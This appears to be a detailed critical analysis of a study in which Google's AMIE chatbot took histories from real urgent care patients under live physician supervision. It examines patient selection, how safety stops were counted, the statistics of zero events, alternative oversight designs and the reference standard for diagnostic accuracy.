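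Brodeur and colleagues write that approximately 10% of urgent care visits "were enrolled in the study". That is true only of the 140 people who agreed by phone, and 26 of them never started a chat. Twenty did not complete the consent form, and six completed it but missed their session. The study's results describe patients from about 7% of visits. (The share of patients could be slightly higher, since some people may have had more than one urgent care visit.)

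By far the largest drop came before the first row of the table, and it is the least explained. The preprint's text gives 1,452 visits and 140 verbal consents, but not how many patients were ineligible, couldn't be reached or refused. Almost half of eligible patients agreed to take part if 300 visits met the entry rules, but only 14% did if 1,000 met them. The lower rate would mean that the participants were a much more self-selected group.

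Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, a completion rate of 87.7%. With so few patients, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 92%. The other 14 fall into three groups:

- Seven had technical trouble on their side or departed from the study protocol. The preprint does not separate the two.
- Five could not finish because the system failed.
- Two turned out during the chat to meet an exclusion rule, one because of pregnancy and the other because of mental health.

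In their discussion, Brodeur and colleagues say that device problems kept roughly 7% of enrolled patients from completing the study. Seven of 114 is 6%, and those seven include the protocol deviations, so the figure looks slightly high unless it also counts some of the system failures. The team acknowledges that the figure understates the difficulty, because the entry rules had already excluded people without a suitable computer. Many patients who finished needed help first. The supervisors described trouble with study-specific passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing.

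Most of that trouble came from the supervision arrangements. The supervisors said patients took to the chat quickly once they were connected. A version of AMIE built into the patient portal might avoid many of these problems, although the five system failures would still need fixing.

The two late exclusions are worrying, even though there were only two. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the patient's record did not match what the patient wanted to talk about. People often book an appointment for one thing and raise another, sometimes because the real reason is hard to tell a receptionist. A clinic therefore can't rely on the booking to keep certain topics away from a chatbot. The safety count of 100 conversations also leaves out these two, although they involved subjects the team had decided to keep out of the study.

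Two of the 100 patients then missed their visits. Brodeur and colleagues consider the 98% attendance a good sign but add that the study may have attracted patients who were highly engaged in their care. That seems likely, since people willing to complete a consent form, join a video call and describe their symptoms to a chatbot will probably also show up to see the doctor.

### How the patients differed from the clinic's usual ones

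More than half of urgent care visits at the practice were by people over 60, but the study's patients were younger. Of the 98, 51% were under 50, 39% were 50 or older, and 10% did not give an age. Even if everyone who withheld their age was over 50, older patients would still have been underrepresented.

The patients matched the clinic better on sex and ethnicity. Women made up 68% of the study's patients and 74% of urgent care visits, while White patients made up 49% and 52%. These small gaps may come from missing answers, because the percentages include in their totals eight patients who did not complete the survey before the chat. Among the 90 who did, about 74% were women and 53% were White. The study group was 26% Black or African American, 8% Hispanic or Latino and 5% Asian, but the preprint's text gives no clinic-wide figures for these groups.

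The study also has no clinic-wide figures for the traits most likely to affect a text chat. Just over half of the patients (55%) said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms by themselves, and 46% gave themselves the top rating for using technology. English was the language spoken at home for 86%. Chatbot use varied, with 37% using one several times a week and 38% less than once a month or never. Almost a quarter (24%) had already used one for their own health. So the study did not attract only chatbot enthusiasts, but they may still have made up a larger share of participants than of the clinic's patients.

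The patients' medical problems differed as well. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the diagnoses of the study's patients, and those from all new urgent care visits in the period, into the same categories. These are the ones with some of the widest gaps:

| Type of diagnosis | Study patients | All urgent care visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions, rashes and bites | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Low back or neck pain | 12.2% | 5.0% |
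| Effects of or reactions to medicines | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Upper respiratory, eye, ear, nose and throat | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| Metabolic and hormonal | 0% | 6.4% |
| Other (rare or complex codes) | 8.2% | 20.5% |

Chance alone would rarely leave a sample of 98 with no metabolic or hormonal problems, or with so few in the last row. Part of the difference is probably due to the patients' younger age and to the rule of one new complaint per visit, which would tend to exclude people who need their diabetes or thyroid treatment adjusted. Some may also come from how the diagnoses were recorded. The word "codes" in the last category suggests that the clinic-wide figures came from visit records, where diagnoses can be vaguer than those three internists settled on after reading the whole chart.

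### Which way the selection pushes the results

The selection of patients probably favours AMIE on diagnostic accuracy. A younger patient with one new problem has fewer illnesses and medicines that could explain it, so a short list of diagnoses is more likely to include the right one. The study included few rare or complex problems. The patients were also fairly confident with medical forms, and could probably describe their symptoms in writing more clearly than the simulated patients with low English literacy, for whom AMIE had done worse.

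Some of the selection works against AMIE, though. Skin complaints were nearly twice as common in the study as in the clinic, and AMIE could not see a rash. Requiring patients to already belong to the practice matters more for the comparison with PCPs, who could look up years of records that AMIE could not read. This gap in information would have been smaller with patients new to the practice.

The selection more clearly helped the safety record. Besides emergencies, the study excluded pregnancy and mental health, where poor advice from a chatbot could do serious harm. It also had fewer of the older patients whose interviews the supervisors found longest. These patients typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories, and omissions or mix-ups are more likely in such interviews.

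Patients' satisfaction ratings are probably biased upwards too. People who disliked the idea of telling a chatbot about their health could ignore the invitation, so their opinions are missing from the surveys. The $50 payments may have offset this a little by attracting some people who would not have joined out of interest, but they may also have made patients feel more generous towards the chatbot.

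Brodeur and colleagues argue that, apart from age, the participants largely matched the clinic's urgent care population, "suggesting generalizability". They also argue that a busy hospital practice in a large city has the time pressure and the mix of conditions found elsewhere. They concede that using a single site may limit how far the results apply, and that the computer requirement probably made the group younger.

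The argument about time pressure is reasonable, and it supports the finding that a clinic can fit such interviews into its routine. The argument from demographics is weaker, because sex and race are poor guides to how well someone can explain an illness by typing. Age is probably a better guide, and the groups differed in age. The team also describes the study as including "all-comers", in contrast to earlier research limited to settings such as telehealth or advice lines. The study did include both telehealth and office visits, but it had too many entry rules for "all-comers" to be a good description.

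### The clinicians who took part

The PCPs were also volunteers. The team recruited them from those who saw urgent care patients as part of their normal work, and gave them an information sheet on the study's purpose, safety criteria and compensation. Of the practice's 181 clinicians, 77 consented.

| Type of PCP | At the practice | Consented | Study patients booked with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
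| Attending physicians | 56 | 11 | 62 |
| Residents | 110 | 61 | 26 |
| Nurse practitioners | 15 | 5 | 12 |

Most of the 77 clinicians were residents, but attending physicians had most of the patients. The 11 attendings averaged between five and six patients each, and five of them handled the first ten patients in a pilot. At least 35 of the 61 residents had no patients in the study. Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether a patient could join only if their PCP had consented. If so, many of the 1,452 visits would have been ineligible, which would help explain the slow recruitment.

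The distribution of patients among clinicians affects the study's comparison of AMIE with "the PCPs." Nearly two-thirds of the patients were booked with one of 11 fully trained physicians at a teaching hospital, so one or two unusually good or careless attendings could shift the result. An attending had to oversee the final plan for each resident's patients, while the nurse practitioners worked without direct oversight. AMIE may therefore have been compared against a higher standard than it would be in a practice with less senior supervision.

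The clinicians' favourable comments about AMIE warrant more caution. PCPs who thought the project was a waste of time could decline to join, so those who took part were probably more open to AI than the practice as a whole.

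## Supervising the conversations and judging their safety

Seven internists from Beth Israel Deaconess shared the job of AI supervisor, and one of them read each chat live. The supervisor was never the PCP the patient was about to see. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare the arrangement to medical training, in which beginners talk to patients under close supervision and get feedback from senior doctors. But AMIE was supervised more closely than the practice's own residents, because an attending only has to oversee the final plan for a resident's patient. Unlike a resident, AMIE also doesn't learn from corrections, so it will repeat a mistake until its developers change something.

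### What the supervisors did

The supervisor switched off their own camera and microphone once the chat began and followed it on the patient's shared screen. The team had trained the supervisors to interrupt in any of four situations:

- They had an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else.
- The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
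- The patient asked to end the session.

The third criterion requires the most judgement. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, types halfway through that her calf is swollen and she has been short of breath since this morning. Those could be signs of a blood clot that has travelled to her lungs, and the supervisor should stop the chat if AMIE keeps asking about her running shoes. The decision is less clear if AMIE only suggests that she keep jogging on a heel that might be fractured, and physicians might disagree about whether to interrupt or wait until the end.

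Brodeur and colleagues say they deliberately left the criteria for stopping a chat flexible, so that many kinds of problem could count. That is sensible for protecting patients, but it makes the number of stops harder to interpret. Each chat had only one supervisor, so the study could not measure how often two supervisors would agree.

After each chat, the supervisor held a debrief on the same call. Supervisors were instructed to deal with any concerns, clarify anything unclear, and correct errors and hallucinations (statements the model had made up). They then completed a short survey for every patient, recording whether there had been a safety stop and, if so, what type.

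The debrief protected patients, but it also made stops less likely. A supervisor who notices a mistake can wait ten minutes and correct it in the debrief, and only needs to stop the conversation if something is urgent or the patient wants to quit. A study with a debrief could therefore have no stops even if the chatbot made a fair number of mistakes.

### The ten-patient pilot

The team paused recruitment after the ten pilot patients, as planned. Staff at the hospital reviewed all the data from those ten, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. They made no changes to the protocol and then recruited the rest.

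A pause like this is good practice because it can reveal an obvious fault before many patients encounter it. But ten conversations are too few to show reliably how often problems occur. For example, a fault that affects one conversation in ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing in the first ten.

### No stops, and a few corrections

The preprint reports no safety stops and describes the three occasions on which a supervisor spoke up, either during the chat or at its end:

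- One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- One clarified the circumstances in which the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE after it told a patient that the date of their surgery was in the future, when the surgery had already taken place.

The third mistake matters because recent surgery can change what a symptom means. A swollen leg, for example, is more worrying a few weeks after an operation because surgery raises the risk of a clot. Brodeur and colleagues don't explain the error. One plausible cause is that Gemini 2.5 Pro used the wrong date, since its training data ended in January 2025 and the chats took place between April and November. If so, developers could probably fix the error by including the date in the prompt.

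The other two remarks are more important because both concerned emergencies. The preprint doesn't make clear whether AMIE had left something out or the supervisor was just being careful. Either way, a physician watching the chat thought the patient needed more than AMIE had provided, and the clinic had already screened these patients for emergencies. A stricter supervisor might have decided that either conversation had potential for clinical harm and recorded a stop.

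Live Well News, reporting on the Lancet version, gives the higher figure of up to six chats in 100 and also mentions one made-up statement. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026), a short post by a physician, mentions "minor hallucinations" and frequent addendums. Most people wouldn't call six chats in 100 frequent, and Live Well News mentions only one made-up statement, so its account is more useful.

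It is unclear why one count is three and the other is six. "As many as six" would fit two overlapping counts, such as three spoken remarks and three written additions, some of which may concern the same chat. The Lancet version may also define a correction more broadly. The made-up statement could be the wrong surgery date or a separate mistake.

Because the sample is small, three corrections in 100 chats are compatible with a true rate between roughly 1% and 9%, and six with a rate between about 2% and 13%. These ranges overlap widely, so it matters less which count is used. Corrections were uncommon on either count, but still significant for a clinic that might run thousands of these chats.

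Another small problem is that the count of stops covers only the 100 finished chats, and a chat that a supervisor stopped might never have counted as finished. It is fairer to count stops among all 114 sessions that patients started. The preprint's reasons for the 14 incomplete sessions don't include a safety stop, so the count appears to remain at zero.

### What zero in 100 rules out

If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of needing a safety stop, the chance that one conversation needs no stop is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 100 in a row need none is (1 − *p*)^100. When *p* is 3%, this is just under 5%. A run of 100 conversations without a stop is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below about 3%, but weak evidence against any rate much lower than that.

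Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three," in which the upper limit for the true rate is about 3 divided by *n* after *n* trials with no events.

| True rate of stops | Chance of none in 100 chats | Chats needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 59 |
| 3 in 100 | 4.8% | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 30,000 |

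If patients had chatted with AMIE before all 1,452 urgent care visits in the study period, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops, and a rate of one in 1,000 would have meant one or two. The Boston result is compatible with both rates, which would lead to very different decisions about whether a clinic needs a live supervisor.

The 3% limit is also a little optimistic. It pools all 100 conversations, but the team changed models halfway through, and 50 conversations without a stop give an upper limit of about 6% for each model. The 3% limit also holds only if supervisors recognised every conversation that needed a stop. If they recognised only half, the pooled limit would double to about 6%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but even well-trained people tend to be bad at watching for a rare event through many uneventful chats.

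Brodeur and colleagues consider 100 patients enough to measure safety and feasibility. That is reasonable for feasibility and common safety problems. If one chat in five had upset the patient or produced dangerous advice, the team would almost certainly have found out. Detecting rare harms would require at least ten times as many patients.

### Harm that would not lead to a stop

A safety stop reflects one physician's judgment during the conversation, when much of the harm a medical chatbot could do would not be visible. AMIE might fail to ask a question that would have revealed a serious illness, and the chat would still seem normal. A patient might be falsely reassured and skip a later appointment, or worry for days about an unlikely diagnosis on the list. The PCP might give too much weight to AMIE's first suggestion, a risk that some supervisors also raised in interviews.

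The study had ways to notice some of this. The review of patients' records after eight weeks could have turned up harm, but it was done to settle the final diagnosis, and the preprint's main text gives no count of harms from it. The PCPs' survey asked whether preparing for the visit with AMIE had been harmful. Of the 44 responses from PCPs who had seen the material, one was "somewhat harmful" and 30% were neutral. The clinical evaluators' safety ratings cover only the stored management plans.

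The supervisor watched the chat, but the preprint describes no check on the summary AMIE generated afterwards before it went to the PCP. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) cites a study of 100 emergency department notes in which GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases. GPT-4 is an older model and had a different task, so the figure is weak evidence of AMIE's error rate, but it does show why someone should check the summary separately from the conversation. It is also unclear whether a supervisor's spoken corrections reached the PCP, who might otherwise have read the wrong surgery date in the transcript.

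Every patient also had two physicians or nurse practitioners who could catch AMIE's mistakes before they did lasting harm. The supervisor could correct a mistake within minutes, and PCPs saw nearly all the patients within five days. If AMIE did make a dangerous omission, one of the two may have corrected it. The safety record therefore reflects the whole arrangement, and AMIE's own contribution to it is unknown.

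Google words this carefully in some places but not in others. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam cite the absence of stops as evidence of AMIE's "conversational safety", which is a usefully narrow phrase. The preprint's conclusion mentions the human oversight in the same sentence as the safety finding. But its section on future directions says the study "establishes" that such conversations before urgent care visits are safe, and 100 supervised chats can't support that claim.

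### Patients who knew a doctor was watching

The patients could not see or hear the supervisor, but they knew that a physician was reading every word. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's apparent performance may have benefited from the Hawthorne effect, in which people often behave differently when they know that someone is observing them.

The team's main example is that patients probably pushed AMIE less than they would have in private. Someone alone at home might paste in an article claiming a sore throat needs antibiotics, or keep arguing until the chatbot agrees. Earlier research has found such material can make a language model's answers less safe. The Boston study could do little to test this.

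A physician on the line could also have kept an anxious patient calm, which would reduce stops under the second criterion. Some patients may have said less about alcohol, drugs or sex with a physician listening, but that effect is probably smaller because they knew the transcript would go to their PCP anyway.

All of these effects would weaken or disappear in a clinic that offered AMIE without a live supervisor. The safety record would therefore be least informative about that arrangement, which would save physicians the most time.

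### No emergencies to recognise

The clinic's triage staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, and none of the patients went to emergency care as a result of the study. Brodeur and colleagues therefore concede that AMIE's ability to handle an emergency with a real patient remains unstudied. The study does offer mild reassurance that AMIE does not often send patients to the emergency department unnecessarily, since frequent false alarms would quickly have caused problems.

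The team replies that AMIE has been trained to recommend immediate action, such as a visit to the emergency department, when necessary. But the papers they cite describe earlier versions. The clinic version had no medical fine-tuning, so it could only have learned this from its prompts or from Gemini's general training. In the first study with actors, advice on when to escalate was also one of the few areas where AMIE was not clearly better than the PCPs.

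Screening at the time of booking does not remove the problem entirely. A patient's condition can change in the days before the visit, and the two patients excluded during their chats show that the recorded reason for a booking can be wrong. Sorin and Klang give the invented example of a patient who reports a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. They argue that a system should bring the new symptom to a triage clinician's attention before it asks anything more about the rash. They also want patients to be able to get urgent help without finishing the interview. (Klang works at Beth Israel Deaconess but was not part of the AMIE study.)

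In Boston, the supervisor did that job. Research staff ordinarily emailed the PCP a transcript after the chat, so it could not serve as an alarm. A clinic that removed the supervisor would have to decide which answers trigger an alert, who receives it and how fast that person must respond. It could not rely on patients to notice the danger. Sorin and Klang cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public in which help from a language model did not make people better at choosing what to do in fictional medical scenarios.

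### Supervision that takes less of a physician's time

Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision "resource intensive" but suggest it can serve as the gold standard. The preprint's main text doesn't report how many minutes it took per patient. As a rough illustration, if the set-up, chat and debrief took 30 minutes together, covering all 1,452 urgent care visits would have taken 726 hours, or about 20 hours of a physician's time every week. Few practices short of doctors could spare that, and it would probably cancel out any time the PCPs saved.

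Other developers have used lighter forms of supervision, and Google has tested one with actors.

| System | What a clinician does | Demand on clinicians' time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE in Boston | Watches the whole chat and can interrupt | The full length of every chat, plus the debrief |
| AMIE with delayed review | Edits the diagnoses and plan before the patient sees them | One review per patient, at a convenient time |
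| Mo (Alan) | Rates each reply within 15 minutes | Every reply, with someone always on call |
| Therabot | Monitors all replies and contacts the patient if one is unsafe | Every reply, plus occasional calls |
| Hippocratic AI | Takes over when the software hands off a patient | Only the conversations handed off, and from nurses |

Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes the version with delayed review, which Google tested in a simulated study in 2025. AMIE takes the patient's history but is instructed not to give individual medical advice. It then writes a detailed note with a list of diagnoses and a management plan. A primary care physician opens the note in a review screen called the "clinician cockpit", revises the diagnoses and plan, and sends the patient a message with the result.

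The study compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who took histories under the same restriction. Brodeur and colleagues report that AMIE did better than all of them at giving the overseeing physician a useful history, diagnoses and plan. But Google Research cautions that the workflow was designed around AI and that the clinicians had no training in it. The comparison probably favours AMIE, because doctors don't usually question a patient and then decline to say what they think.

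Delayed review is stricter than the Boston arrangement in one respect, because a physician can correct a wrong diagnosis before the patient sees it. In Boston, patients saw AMIE's list of diagnoses before any physician had approved it, and the supervisor could only correct it afterwards. The weakness of delayed review is that nobody is watching the conversation if the patient becomes distressed or describes an emergency.

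The three remarks from the preprint illustrate the trade-off. A physician reviewing AMIE's note could have spotted the impossible surgery date and added advice to the message about when to seek emergency care. However, the patient with a possible emergency would have had to wait until someone opened the note. That patient turned out to be fine, but such a delay could harm someone with a real emergency.

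Mo, a chatbot from the health insurer Alan, shortens the wait to 15 minutes. That should be soon enough to correct most bad advice, provided the patient doesn't act on it at once. A physician can also cover several conversations instead of waiting while one patient types. But physicians then have to rate a constant stream of replies, most of them presumably harmless, and they may start to skim after hundreds of acceptable ones.

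People also read every reply from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and staff contact the patient after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern. This can catch a crisis that worsens over days, but the patient may have read something harmful before staff get in touch. The Boston study excluded the kind of patients who use Therabot. Brodeur and colleagues say their result is consistent with the low intervention rates for Mo and Therabot, but the three systems differ so much in patients, tasks and grounds for intervening that the agreement is only slightly reassuring.

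Hippocratic AI, which makes software agents for healthcare, requires the least work from clinicians. Its agents hand the conversation to a nurse when necessary, and the company limits them to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. The hand-off depends on the agent detecting a problem, so it would miss errors that the agent makes with confidence. That may be acceptable for low-risk tasks, but it would be much riskier for AMIE, which suggests diagnoses. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses was unrelated to their accuracy.

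## Checking AMIE's diagnoses against the final diagnosis

The team measured how often AMIE was right by comparing its diagnoses with the final diagnoses that three internists took from the 98 patients' records. For about a third of the patients, the strongest evidence in those records was the opinion of the PCP, who may have read AMIE's list before forming it.

The figures in this section come from the preprint. The main one, 90%, seems to be unchanged in the Lancet version, since Yesil gives the same figure in a summary of the peer-reviewed results.

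### How the internists chose a final diagnosis

Eight weeks after each visit, the internists settled on what Brodeur and colleagues call "the most reasonable final diagnosis", without seeing AMIE's output.

Eight weeks is long enough to diagnose most urgent care complaints. By then a scan has usually come back, and a patient whose antibiotic didn't work has probably returned. Eight weeks may be too short for an illness that develops slowly or for a patient still waiting to see a specialist. The term "most reasonable" also fits, because some of these patients will never have a certain diagnosis.

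The wait gave the internists information that AMIE did not have. The standard for a correct diagnosis should be based on the best information available, but this makes the test hard for AMIE, which sometimes had to diagnose from a text chat a condition that a lab later detected in a sample.

### Scoring a list on the Bond/Graber scale

Two of the three internists then compared AMIE's lists with the final diagnoses, this time with access to the chat transcripts. They used the five-point Bond/Graber scale, which Bond, Graber and their co-authors had applied in 2012 to computer programs that suggest diagnoses. A list scores 5 if it includes the actual diagnosis and 4 if it includes "something very close, but not exact". It scores lower if its closest entry is only related to the diagnosis, or if it has nothing close.

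The team counted a score of 4 or 5 as a match. For lists with those scores, the two physicians recorded how far down the matching entry was. They scored separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. The preprint does not report how often they disagreed, which would have helped show how easy it is to tell a 4 from a 3.

Suppose AMIE listed plantar fasciitis first, a stress fracture of the heel bone second, and a trapped nerve third for Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel. Its score would depend on the diagnosis in her record eight weeks later.

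| Ruth's final diagnosis (invented) | Nearest entry on the list | Likely score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plantar fasciitis | First, exact | 5 | Match at the first entry |
| Stress fracture of the heel bone | Second, exact | 5 | Match in the top three, but not first |
| Partial tear of the plantar fascia | First, very close | 4 | Match at the first entry |
| Inflamed Achilles tendon | Related at best | 2 or 3 | Miss |

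The partial tear shows that the rule can be lenient. It affects the same band of tissue as plantar fasciitis, so a 4 seems fair, but Ruth might need to rest a torn fascia, while the treatment for AMIE's first entry would have been to stretch it. The rule is still defensible, because the recorded diagnosis and AMIE's list often describe the same problem at different levels of detail. A list that includes "viral cold" shouldn't fail because the specific virus is in the record.

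Of the 88 lists counted as matches, 80 scored 5 and eight scored 4. If only exact matches counted, AMIE would have included the final diagnosis for 82% of patients instead of 90%. The preprint doesn't report how many of the eight near matches were first on their lists. If all eight were, AMIE's first entry was exactly right for only 47 of 98 patients.

Of the ten lists that missed, eight scored 3, one scored 2 and one scored 1, so most weren't far off. But the scores don't measure how much a miss mattered. Overlooking a cancer is much more serious than overlooking a pulled muscle, and Brodeur and colleagues don't describe the ten cases.

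### How often AMIE's list included the final diagnosis

| Entries counted | Patients with a match | Share of 98 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 55 | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| First two | 68 | 69% | 60% to 79% |
| First three | 73 | 75% | 66% to 83% |
| First five | 83 | 85% | 78% to 92% |
| First seven | 88 | 90% | 84% to 96% |
| First ten | 88 | 90% | 84% to 96% |

(Strictly, 73 of 98 is 74.49%. The preprint's 75% looks like the result of rounding twice.)

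The intervals are wide because the study had only 98 patients. AMIE's first entry might be right for fewer than half of such patients, or for nearly two-thirds. The intervals reflect the uncertainty from the small sample, but not possible mistakes in the final diagnoses.

The second diagnosis on AMIE's list was correct for another 13 patients, so AMIE often ranked the right answer second. Each later entry added far fewer patients, and those after the seventh added none.

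News accounts have tended to cite the 90% figure, and some have described it wrongly. Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, writes that Google "got the correct diagnosis 90 percent of the time". AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct for 56% of the 98 patients and wrong for the other 43. For 33 of those 43, the correct diagnosis was lower on its list. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe the 90% accurately, as the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was among AMIE's "top 7 diagnostic possibilities".

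The 90% figure is still useful if the list is meant to keep the PCP from overlooking something, because it estimates how often the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. But a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, and each extra entry is another condition for the PCP to consider and the patient to worry about.

The 90% figure also has no baseline. A textbook list of the seven most common causes of heel pain would include the right one for most people with a sore heel, without anyone interviewing them. The same is true of back pain and sore throats, and back, neck and upper respiratory problems made up about a quarter of the study's cases. The team did not test fixed lists like this, so it is hard to know how much AMIE's interviews contributed to the result.

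### Diagnoses with and without a test behind them

After the study, one internist went back through the records and labelled how each final diagnosis had come about. A diagnosis could rest on a test (such as a scan, a blood test or a heart tracing), on a specialist's opinion, on both, or only on what the PCP thought at the visit. The preprint gives overlapping totals, which work out to these four groups:

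| Basis of the final diagnosis | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Test, no specialist | 32 |
| Test and specialist | 14 |
| Specialist, no test | 17 |
| PCP's opinion only | 35 |

Forty-six patients had a diagnosis confirmed by a test, and 52 did not. Brodeur and colleagues report that AMIE's accuracy was high among the 46 and tended to be higher among the 52. It also tended to be higher among the 35 whose diagnosis rested only on the PCP's opinion, according to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam. Brodeur and colleagues give no percentages for these groups in the preprint's text, but they report that the differences were not significant.

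That is weak evidence that accuracy was the same, because groups this small would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be distinguished from chance. The same was true of the comparison between the two Gemini models.

The team ran this analysis because a test widens the gap between what AMIE knew and what the internists knew later. AMIE's accuracy did not collapse on the 46 patients who had tests, which is reassuring, and those results are the study's best evidence that AMIE's lists were good. The 52 patients who needed no test may also have had simpler problems, which would explain a higher score among them even if the standard was sound.

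But the standard is weaker for those patients. Many urgent care complaints go away by themselves, and doctors don't order a scan for a foot that has stopped hurting. Suppose Ruth really had a small stress fracture, but her PCP diagnosed plantar fasciitis and the heel healed because she gave up jogging for a month. Her record and her final diagnosis would both say plantar fasciitis. AMIE would score a 5 for making the same mistake as the PCP, and would lose the point if it correctly put the fracture first.

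Mistakes like these can raise or lower AMIE's score. They probably raise it more often, because the patient told AMIE and the PCP much the same story, and a misleading story can lead both to the same wrong diagnosis. For the 35 patients with only the PCP's opinion, the study's accuracy figure measures only agreement with the PCP. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this is "a less robust reference standard".

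### How AMIE's list could have affected the record

The PCPs received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the visit, so their opinions were not independent of it. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and for 44 of those they said they had looked at the material beforehand. Since the other 38 visits have no survey, the number of visits before which PCPs had seen AMIE's diagnoses is between 44 and 82.

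Ruth's PCP might open the email, see plantar fasciitis at the top of AMIE's list, press on her heel, find nothing to contradict it and record "plantar fasciitis". Without the email, the same PCP might have recorded "heel pain" or "Achilles tendinitis". Eight weeks later, the internists read the record and adopt the PCP's diagnosis. AMIE's list can therefore influence their diagnosis even though they haven't seen it.

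Even the wording could matter. A PCP who borrows AMIE's exact term may turn what would have been a 4 into a 5.

The study provides no good way to measure this effect, but a rough calculation shows that it could be important. If reading AMIE's list had changed the recorded diagnosis for ten of the 35 patients, each time to match AMIE's first entry, the first-entry figure without that influence would be 45 of 98, or 46%. Ten is an arbitrary number, and the real one could be zero, since PCPs may have ignored the list or reached the same diagnosis without it.

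The PCP may also have agreed with AMIE because it suggested the right diagnosis, one the PCP would otherwise have missed. The list is meant to help in this way, but the record looks the same whether AMIE corrected the PCP or misled them.

This problem affects test results much less. A throat swab gives the same result whatever the PCP has read. A smaller worry is that AMIE's list could affect which tests the PCP orders, since a test can only confirm a condition that someone thought to look for.

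The preprint doesn't compare AMIE's accuracy for patients whose PCP had seen the list with its accuracy for patients whose PCP had not. With only 16 known visits in the second group, that comparison would have been very imprecise. A better solution for a future study would be to have PCPs write down their diagnoses before they open AMIE's list. That would defeat some of the purpose of sending the list before the visit, so a study might do it for only some patients.

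### No accuracy figure for the PCPs

The study gives little basis for judging whether 56% is good. It reports how often AMIE's first, third or seventh entry matched the final diagnosis, but gives no equivalent figures for the PCPs. Its only comparison of AMIE with the PCPs uses the clinical evaluators' ratings of shortened lists, which is a different measure.

The team had some data on the PCPs' own differential diagnoses. The internists extracted them from the records, and the survey after each visit also asked the PCP for a numbered list of any length.

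For many patients, though, the comparison would have been meaningless, because the final diagnosis was the PCP's opinion and the PCP was bound to score close to 100%. A sensible comparison would use only the 46 patients with a test result and score both lists the same way. Even then, the PCPs would have the advantage of an examination, the patient's record and AMIE's list, but it would still be interesting to know whether they got 60% or 95%.

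Other AMIE studies are not much help in judging the Boston result, because the patients, the models and the methods for determining the correct diagnosis all differed. The first diagnosis on AMIE's list was correct in 91% of the acted cases in the video study and 29% of the published puzzle cases, and the Boston figure is in between. The acted cases had scripts that supplied the clues, so accuracy was likely to be somewhat lower with real patients even if AMIE interviewed them equally well.

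### Following AMIE's list through the conversation

After each turn, AMIE's program logged the reasoning, including a probability for every diagnosis on the working list, so the team could examine how the list changed as well as the final list.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the checking. It extracted the list of possible diagnoses and their probabilities from AMIE's notes for each turn. Given the final diagnosis, it then marked which entries were correct and gave the whole list a Bond/Graber score. The team also tracked AMIE's confidence in its first entry and the entropy of the list, which is high when AMIE spreads its probabilities evenly and low when it puts most of the probability on one diagnosis.

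The team also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from what turned out to be true. In this study, it is the average of (1 − *p*)² over the conversations, where *p* is the total probability that AMIE gave to entries judged correct. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that AMIE gave the correct diagnosis no probability in any conversation.

Suppose that early in the chat AMIE gives Ruth a 60% chance of plantar fasciitis, 25% of a stress fracture and 15% of a trapped nerve. By the end, the figures are 85%, 10% and 5%.

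| Ruth's final diagnosis (invented) | Brier score early on | Brier score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plantar fasciitis | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 | (1 − 0.85)² = 0.02 |
| Stress fracture | (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56 | (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 |

AMIE becomes more confident in both rows, and the entropy of its predictions falls by the same amount in each. The Brier score improves only if AMIE becomes more confident in the correct diagnosis.

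Brodeur and colleagues divided the conversations into 55 "successful" ones, where the first diagnosis on AMIE's list matched the final diagnosis, and 43 "unsuccessful" ones. In the successful conversations, AMIE's lists were much more accurate from the first turn and improved with further questions. In the unsuccessful ones, the lists were about as accurate at the end as at the start. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between them.

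"Unsuccessful" is a harsh label, since 33 of those 43 lists included the final diagnosis further down, 18 of them in second or third place.

The bigger problem is that the team sorted the conversations by whether AMIE's first entry was right at the end, then looked at how accuracy had changed along the way. Suppose AMIE's questions were worthless, and its first entry was right in a random half of the chats at the start and in another random half at the end. Accuracy would appear to climb from 50% to 100% among the chats that ended with the right first entry, and to drop from 50% to zero among the rest. Someone looking only at the first group would conclude that the questions had greatly improved AMIE's diagnoses.

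The real analysis is less circular than that. The team sorted the chats by the first entry but also tracked the top three and the Bond/Graber score, so the unsuccessful chats could still improve on those measures. They didn't get worse, so accuracy across all 98 chats must have gone up, and AMIE's questions seem to have helped on average. But the claim that further questions helped only when the conversation went well is partly a result of how the team defined "going well".

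The early difference is more informative, because the sorting did not require the successful chats to start ahead. Some complaints apparently point to the right diagnosis almost immediately. This also fits the suspicion that a fixed list of common causes would have done fairly well.

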